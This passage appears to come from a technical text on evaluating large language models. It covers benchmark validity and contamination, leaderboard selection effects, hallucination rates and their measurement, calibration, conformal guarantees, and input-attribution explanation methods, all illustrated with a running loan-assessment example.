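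Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmarks meet this standard. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed 46,114 articles down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed an LLM benchmark. A team of 29 experts then coded these articles. About 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The coding required considerable judgement, and agreement between reviewers on a sample of 46 articles was moderate, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

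Many benchmarks break the assumption that test cases resemble the cases a model handles in use. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

The missing error bars matter most for small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex work on a computer's command line, has only 66 tasks, so by the formula above, a score of 57% has an interval of about 12 points either way. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that four leading models scored between 57% and 64% on this test in September 2026. Giving all the models the same tasks cancels some of the noise, but the order of these four is still uncertain.

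The scoring rule can affect how good a model looks as much as the tasks do. GDP.pdf, a benchmark on long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria written by experts, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would get about the same score, failing roughly two thirds of the tasks.

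An average of several benchmarks doesn't measure performance on one fixed task. The Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, combines nine benchmarks and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. If a lender used it to choose a model for reliable summaries of loan files, half of the score would come from coding and science. Other weights would also be reasonable, and they could change the order of models with similar averages.

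### Test questions in the training data

If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination, and it means the test cases no longer resemble new ones. The lender can easily prevent it for the loan formula by setting some applications aside. But LLM developers train on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions may circulate with their answers. Bean and colleagues found that about two in five benchmarks reused existing material, which makes contamination more likely.

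One remedy is to write questions about events after the training data end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. It reports substantially higher results for Astra on that version too, which suggests that memory doesn't account for the whole improvement. A new version is also useful because the old one can't measure further progress once a model scores 100%.

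The other remedy is to keep the questions secret. Benchmarks with private questions now make up 60% of the weight in the Intelligence Index. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes or judge how closely the questions resemble their own work.

Each benchmark needs its own test for contamination, because a high score alone doesn't prove it. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, has both public and private questions. If the public ones had leaked into training data, models should score higher on them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares the two sets for 86 models. On a scale from −100 to 100, public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, and their correlation with private scores was 0.991, so leaks evidently made little difference.

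### Votes in place of correct answers

There may be no correct answer to compare with a letter or a piece of advice. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, replaces the ground truth with votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same mathematical form as the loan formula. On the usual scale for such ratings, the probability that model A beats model B is

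P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests between 243 models and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

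A gap of 17 points is within the margin of error, about 21 points either way for each copy. The distortion arises when a company can discard the lower score. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so a company would also be selecting the one that Arena voters happened to like most.

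Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such training by tuning a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. So a model can become much better at the Arena without becoming much better in general. The researchers acknowledge that some of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. Their data end in April 2025, so the site's current policies may differ.

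*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from these findings that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users on typical queries. That goes beyond the evidence, because Singh and colleagues did not test whether voters preferred persuasive answers to correct ones. Still, voters often can't tell which answer is correct. A borrower comparing two explanations of the same loan refusal may well pick the clearer one, even if it misstates the law. For qualities such as tone and clarity, though, readers' preferences may be the best ground truth available.

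### Equal scores, different rates of guessing

AA-Omniscience shows how much a single number can hide even when every question has a correct answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Each has a short, exact answer. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Another LLM sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), which gives three measures:

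accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Argon it was 4%. The 59% is a share of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model, so it had fewer of these questions than most models did.

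Argon and the earlier GPT-6 Astra are a closer match, because Artificial Analysis gave them the same overall score in September 2026. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 42 | 43 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 7.5% | 19% |

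GPT-6 Astra gave more correct answers than Argon, but also two and a half times as many wrong ones. Their net scores are almost level because the formula adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If it subtracted k points for a wrong answer, Argon would score 50 − 7.5k and GPT-6 Astra about 63 − 19k, which are equal when k is about 1.1. Argon is therefore better for anyone to whom a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which probably includes a lender answering borrowers' questions about their legal rights. GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who checks every answer anyway.

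The Intelligence Index now gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the difference between a rate of 59% and one of 4% changes the score by less than 3 points. A model can therefore improve overall while guessing more. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 59% compared with 50% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). More capable models don't have to guess more, though. GPT-6 Astra lowered the rate to 50% from the 92% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without losing accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

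A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends on the questions. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Users can't tell from the rate which answers are guesses. For that, they would need the model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

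### No failures in 1,000 trials

Some failures, such as inventing a missed payment, are serious enough that a lender would want none at all. It might test an LLM on 1,000 loan files and find no such failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result in 1,000 independent trials would be (1 − p)^1,000. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the lender can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no more than about 0.3%, or about 3,000 invented missed payments per million responses.

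As a general rule, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to prompts like those in the test.

The same arithmetic applies to the loan formula, but the lender can also rule out some failures without testing, by reading the coefficients. The coefficient for missed payments is negative, so an extra missed payment can never raise an applicant's chance of approval if the other inputs stay the same. Nobody can yet rule out a failure in an LLM by reading its parameters, so evidence about rare failures has to come mostly from testing, which is least informative when failures are rare.

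### Tests for a particular use

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not apply to every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models overall than any other metric. The company is judging its own product, but large differences on the index are hard to dismiss. Argon scored 53, and Google's previous model of that class scored 30. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Argon scored 57%, an improvement of 53 points, far more than the uncertainty from having only 66 tasks. A buyer could reasonably use the index to rule out the older model, but not to choose between Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

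Narrower tests can better match the work people want done. FrontierCode, which is part of the index, has models change the code of real open-source projects and grades them on whether a maintainer would accept the change. A legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. That penalty suits lawyers, but a general average can't weight errors to suit every profession at once.

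The lender can also make its own test. It could draw 400 files at random from last month's applications, have the LLM write its assessments, and check whether each one reports the debt ratio and the number of missed payments correctly. The task is fixed, the files contain the correct values, and the cases resemble those the LLM handles in practice, at least until the applicants change. If 380 assessments are right, the score is 95%, plus or minus about 2 points, and is as meaningful as the loan formula's accuracy.

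Testing the recommendations is harder. Comparing them with the staff's decisions would measure only agreement with the staff. To find out whether they were good, the lender would have to wait until borrowers had repaid or defaulted, and it would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

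## Checking a single response

The loan formula's 90% accuracy is an average, and the formula could be much less accurate for applicants like the one in the example. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test applications had a similar mix of income and debt. If the formula matched the staff's decision for 50 of those 100 and 850 of the other 900, it would be 90% accurate overall but only 50% accurate for applications like this one.

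### Calibration

The formula also gave this applicant a 0.27 probability of approval. That number is more useful if the formula is calibrated, meaning that staff approved about 27% of all applicants who received a probability of 0.27. Similarly, if weather forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The lender can check calibration by collecting, say, 200 held-back applications with predictions between 0.25 and 0.30. If staff approved 55 of them, the formula is well calibrated in this range. If they approved 90, its predictions for such applicants are too low.

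Calibration isn't enough by itself. Staff approved 700 of the 1,000 test applications, so a model that gave every applicant a probability of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, but its output wouldn't distinguish one applicant from another.

The outcome of a single case rarely shows whether the model's prediction was right. If a model gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and the borrower defaults, that estimate may still be right, because it implies that about one in ten such borrowers will default. The lender can test the model's probabilities only by tracking outcomes for many borrowers.

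### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, a 2026 paper, describes the usual version, which needs some held-back cases with known answers. With 99 past applications, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. For each application, subtract from 1 the probability that the formula gave to the staff's actual decision. A high score means that the formula had rated that decision unlikely.
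2. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. The rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the acceptable error rate, here 10%. Suppose this score is 0.6.
3. For a new applicant, keep every decision with a score of at most 0.6, which means a probability of at least 0.4.

The applicant in the example has a 0.27 probability of approval and a 0.73 probability of refusal, so the set contains only "refuse". For someone with a 0.45 probability of approval, the set would contain both decisions, and the lender would know that the formula isn't enough to decide the case.

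The method works because the score of a new applicant from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. This holds however bad the formula is, though a bad formula produces more sets that contain both decisions. But the 90% is again an average over applicants. The sets could be right 94% of the time for most applicants and only half the time for those who resemble this one.

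### Probable words and true claims

An LLM gives every token a probability, but the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. A model might divide its probability among "The applicant missed one payment" (0.4), "There is one missed payment" (0.35) and "The file shows one missed payment" (0.25). All three state the same fact, but none has a probability as high as 0.5. Probability also falls with length, so a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12.

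A probable sentence can also be false. Training adjusts the model to predict what people write, and people repeat misconceptions. The model's own earlier text can also make a false statement probable. If an assessment has already mentioned two missed payments, "both" becomes a likely word later, even if the file shows only one.

The wording problem disappears when the answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Good calibration on such questions doesn't carry over to a page of prose.

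### Twenty claims at 98% each

If a response makes 20 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about a third of such responses contain at least one mistake. With 50 claims, the chance that all of them are right falls to 36%.

Claims in a real response are not independent. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) had small open models write long factual answers and checked the claims against the web. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. This hardly changes the calculation above. If errors clustered by a factor of 1.71 and the average accuracy stayed at 98%, the chance of a response with no errors would still be 67%. Clustering matters more to a reader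 who has already found one error, because the next claim deserves more suspicion.

Accuracy also fell over the course of a response. For the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, the estimated share of unsupported claims on one benchmark rose from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end. The largest model was still more accurate overall on that benchmark, where the web supported 75% of its claims, compared with 37% of the smallest model's. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the relative decline in accuracy within a response tends to grow with size, but that summary is misleading for anyone choosing a model.

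### Why models hallucinate

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. A hallucination can contradict the prompt, for example by citing a missed payment that isn't in the file, or contradict the outside world, for example by citing a lending rule that doesn't exist.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training produces hallucinations even if every training document is correct. They start from the problem of classifying statements as valid or not. Any language model can be used as such a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the share of errors in what the model generates is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are often small. So if nobody could learn to tell the valid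 statements from the false ones, a model that fits its training data well will generate false ones.

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays have no such patterns, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. For such facts, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

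The researchers also argue that post-training doesn't remove the problem, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

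*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) supports the claim about incentives. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for expressing uncertainty as well as for answering correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model then declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. About 60% of its answers were still wrong, so changing the reward only partly solved the problem.

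*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the incentive argument stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess can score, than for open questions, where a model needs some idea of the answer. Chakrabarti objects that missing knowledge can't explain why models also make things up about facts they know. In an essay on ScienceAlert, Xing doubts that new scoring rules would be enough, because users want confident answers and estimating confidence takes extra computation.

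Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM hallucinates on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because the proof counts anything other than the correct answer as a hallucination, apparently including "I don't know".

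### Asking the same question again

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that have the same meaning, which they define as each answer implying the other. They then measure how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for the version that needs only the text of the answers:

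H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose that a lender asks how many payments an applicant has missed, and seven answers amount to one, two to two and one to none. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. But semantic entropy depends on grouping answers by meaning, which can go wrong. In one case, the method separated answers that gave only the year of a product launch from those that gave the full date, and so marked a correct answer as doubtful.

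The main drawback is the repeated sampling. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had an LLM write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. With just one question per claim, a response with 20 claims would need 60 more answers.

Comparing just two answers to the same question can help catch some errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent and declined to answer if they weren't. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%.

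The remaining wrong answers had passed the consistency check. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so the semantic entropy is zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that consistent errors are as frequent or more frequent in larger models, while inconsistent errors are rarer. Sampling again may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve. The check also becomes less effective within a long response. In Chakrabarti's tests, unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the first in a run, and were almost four times as common.

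### Checking claims against sources

Comparing a response with sources can catch a mistake even when the model repeats it consistently. The checker splits the response into separate claims, looks for evidence on each and decides whether the evidence supports it. For a loan assessment, the best source is the loan file. It's easy to check "one missed payment" or a debt ratio of 0.4 against the file, but "the debt ratio is a concern" is a judgement that can't be checked this way. Checking the claims also doesn't reveal what the assessment left out. For claims the file doesn't cover, the checker has to find another source that does, and that source has to be correct.

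Checking requires a search and a decision for every claim, and small error rates add up. Suppose that 50 assessments contain 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. A checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones would flag 18 false claims and about 20 true ones. More than half of its warnings would be mistaken, and it would miss two false claims.

### Judges and stated confidence

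A second LLM can judge the response, with or without sources. This takes only one more model run, but Kalai and colleagues warn that LLM graders may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. The judge may also approve a misconception that both models learned. However, *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that consistent errors often differ between LLMs, and that adding evidence from a second model's internal activity made them considerably easier to detect.

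Asking the model that wrote the answer takes even less computation. The model can state its confidence as a number, or a program can read the probability the model gives to "false" when asked whether the answer is true. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets. The table gives the range of AUCs for some of these methods across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

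| Check | Extra cost | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A short reply | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Model's probability that its answer is false | One short run | 0.68–0.77 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Contradictions between samples (SelfCheckGPT) | Five more answers | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Perplexity of the answer | Almost none | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 |
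| Classifier trained on internal activity (SAPLMA) | Labelled examples and access to the model | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 |

Semantic entropy did much worse than in 2024, and even perplexity, which has the wording problem described above, beat it on questions. The reason for the drop is unclear because Li and colleagues used newer models, more kinds of task and half as many samples, and had an LLM decide which answers were wrong. All the checks in the table were weaker on summaries, which are closer to a loan assessment than trivia questions are. A lender that used stated confidence to choose which assessments to review would do little better than choosing at random.

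These models are small, but stronger ones can be overconfident too. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the four leading models two tests, telling them that declining a question would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer in one and 90% in the other. In both tests, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to text by deleting claims instead of listing possible answers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains the method. The lender would take 99 past assessments, have experts mark every claim as true or false, and give each claim a confidence score from one of the checks above. For each assessment, it would record the highest score given to a false claim, or zero if no claim was false. It would use the 90th smallest of these 99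 numbers as the threshold and delete every claim in a new assessment that scores at or below it. By the earlier argument about ranks, at least 90% of the shortened assessments will contain no false claims.

An assessment can meet the guarantee without being useful, since deleting every claim also removes the false ones. If the scores barely separate true claims from false ones, as with most of the checks on summaries, the method has to delete many true claims to reach 90%. The experts' marking is also expensive, and the lender would have to repeat it if the applicants or the model changed.

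Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument. An assessment might lose the sentence with the debt ratio but keep "this is above our limit". *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version that uses a map of which claims depend on which to keep the remaining text coherent, but the map must be correct. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead changes the model's sampling to make responses made up of high-scoring claims more likely. At the same target for factual accuracy, the results were more useful than those from deleting claims afterwards.

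As with the loan formula, the 90% is an average and may not hold for every kind of prompt. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method to give guarantees for separate groups of prompts. A lender could then ask for a 90% guarantee for self-employed applicants as well as overall, but not for one particular applicant.

### A wrong answer with several possible causes

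Suppose an assessment mentions two missed payments and the file shows one. The model may have copied the number from another part of the file, the software may have drawn an unlikely token, or the training data may have contained many applicants with similar debts who had missed two payments. Comparing the assessment with the file reveals the error but not its cause, and the lender would need a different remedy for each cause. Sampling again can help a little, because an unlikely draw is a poor explanation if ten runs all produce "two", but it can't distinguish between the other two causes.

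Schneider argues that explanations can help people find hallucinations. Checking a response is less helpful for finding out why the model produced it, especially when the response has no errors. An assessment that gets every fact right and recommends a justified refusal would pass all of these checks, even if the model had based its recommendation on the applicant's surname.

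## Explaining one output by its inputs and training data

A lender that suspects an LLM's recommendation to refuse a loan depended on the applicant's surname can change the surname and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes. Most methods for explaining a single output similarly alter parts of the input and measure the effect on the output. Other methods look for the training documents that contributed to the output.

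### Shapley values

In most models, unlike the loan formula, the inputs interact. For example, a model might predict 0.1 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. Adding A raises the prediction by 0.2 if B is absent and by 0.6 if B is present, so it isn't obvious how much of the 0.8 is due to A.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which one could add the features. If v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are present, the value of feature i out of n features is

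φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

A: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4

B: ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3

The values add up to 0.7, the difference between the predictions with both features and with neither. This property, completeness, makes Shapley values look like the contributions in the loan table, but they contain less information. A model in which A always adds 0.4 and B always adds 0.3 has the same Shapley values, yet removing A from the full input would lower its prediction by 0.4, compared with 0.6 in the original model.

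SHAP, the method in the LendingClub study, applies Shapley values to machine learning. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases, usually from the training data. The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature, so the computation grows quickly. A loan file of 20 sentences has 2²⁰ sets, or 1,048,576, and each would need at least one run of the model. In practice, SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets.

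### LIME and counterfactuals for a loan

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a particular case. A lender could use it on a model with thousands of decision trees:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debt ratios and numbers of missed payments.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the real application.
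4. Fit a linear model to the results, using these weights.
5. Use the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

LIME would recover the loan formula's coefficients almost exactly if it were applied to the log-odds. If it were applied to the probabilities instead, it would give only the slope near this applicant, where an extra thousand of income adds about 0.8 percentage points.

Checking a counterfactual explanation, by contrast, takes only one run of the model. An income of 75 thousand would have reversed the formula's refusal, as would a debt ratio of 0.06 instead of 0.4, or an income of 55 thousand with no missed payment.

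Which of these changes is smallest depends on how much income counts as equal to one missed payment, which the formula doesn't specify. The smallest change also isn't always useful to the applicant, who can't undo a payment missed last year.

### What counts as a feature, and as removing it?

To use SHAP or LIME, an analyst has to decide how to divide the prompt, how to remove a part of it, and how to represent the response as a number. Suppose the file contains the sentence "The applicant has not missed a payment since 2019." If each word is a feature, removing "not" reverses the meaning, so "not" may get the highest score in the file. If each sentence is a feature, the score covers the whole statement. If each document is a feature, the analyst learns only that the payment history mattered.

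If the lender deletes the line "Missed payments: 1", the LLM may treat the missing information as a warning sign. Changing the line to "Missed payments: 0" instead tests the effect of a clean record. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method that can replace the deleted words with a blank marker or have another language model fill the gap.

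Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that turns a response into a number a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log probability of the original response, y₁ to y_ℓ, given an altered prompt x:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

For a one-token response, this is the log probability of a label, so the usual explanation of a classifier is a special case. For longer responses, the number can fall because the model would now phrase the same assessment differently, which is the wording problem described earlier.

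When a model returns only text, as many commercial models do, MExGen runs the altered prompt and measures how similar the new response is to the original, for example with a second model that estimates whether one text implies the other. The choice of measure affects the explanation. Two of the text-only measures produced rankings of the input's parts that had an average correlation of 0.75 in a test on news summaries and 0.83 in a test on short answers.

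### Tracing a text to sentences and passages

MExGen limits the number of runs by starting with whole sentences and splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used it to find the sentence that mattered most for a short answer, and then the words that mattered most in that sentence. MExGen can score the parts in two main ways. L-SHAP is a version of SHAP that removes a part only together with its near neighbours. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes only a few parts at a time and makes, say, ten altered copies per part, whereas LIME makes thousands by default.

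To test the explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measured how much the output score changed. A larger change means that the method found parts with more effect. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing version of SHAP for text, and with removing one part at a time. The scores are comparable only within a row:

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
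|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSUM), DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

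C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the difference was clear only for DistilBart, the smallest model. Removing one part at a time did nearly as well in three of the five rows. The main weakness of this simpler method is that it handles repeated information badly. If a file mentions the missed payment twice, deleting either mention may not change the output, in which case both score zero. Shapley values would give each mention half the credit. L-SHAP would miss both if they were far apart, because it would never remove them together.

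Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of DistilBart's summaries to 88 machine learning practitioners. The participants thought explanations based on a similarity measure were more faithful than those based on log probability, although the automated tests had shown no such advantage. The researchers infer that explainers may sometimes work just as well with access only to a model's text. That seems too optimistic, since the participants couldn't see what had produced the summaries. As the researchers acknowledge, the study measured perceptions, so it tested plausibility.

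Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, address a narrower problem, which is to find the passages in the supplied documents that led a model to make a particular statement. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, so that each has an even chance of staying in.
3. Compute the probability that the model would still give to the original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
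4. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets most weights to zero. If the line that records the missed payment has a weight of 3, including it multiplies the odds of the statement by e³, or about 20. The weights resemble the loan formula's coefficients, but they apply to only one statement in one response. In an example with 98 sentences, two accounted for nearly all the effect, and 32 runs were enough to find them.

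The researchers tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how much removing the highest-ranked sentences lowered the statement's probability, and how well the weights predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as methods based on attention, gradients or similar wording, and at least as well as removing sentences one at a time, which takes one run per sentence. Attention was nearly as good for Llama but poor for Phi-3-mini.

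ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the response fixed when it explains a later statement, so it misses any effect that an input passage has through that earlier part. Removing the line about the missed payment may barely affect the third paragraph of an assessment if the first paragraph already mentions the payment.

### Distances between texts and contrasting prompts

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME to models that return only text. The method runs the model on slightly edited copies of a prompt and uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each new response is from the original. If each word is a point in a space where similar words are close together, this distance is the least total movement that turns the words of one text into those of the other. A weighted linear model then estimates how much each word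 of the prompt affects the distance, and a heatmap shows the results.

A distance measures how much a response changed but not in which direction, so a word that makes refusal more likely can get the same score as one that makes approval more likely. This distance also ignores word order, so it is zero between "approve, not refuse" and "refuse, not approve".

The abstract reports "reliable human-aligned attributions" for GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all now old models. The evidence is thin. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis on the same method, tested whether the explanations were stable on ten prompts, but tested how consistent they were and how well the linear model matched the LLM on only one, "What is the meaning of life?" Also, agreement with human expectations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is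 faithful to how the model produced its output.

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search for a contrasting prompt instead of scoring words. This is a kind of counterfactual, called a contrastive explanation. An LLM's response has no label to reverse, so the user chooses a function g that compares the new response with the original, such as how strongly one contradicts the other. CELL then looks for the prompt x that is closest to the original prompt x₀ and meets a threshold δ:

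minimize distance(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

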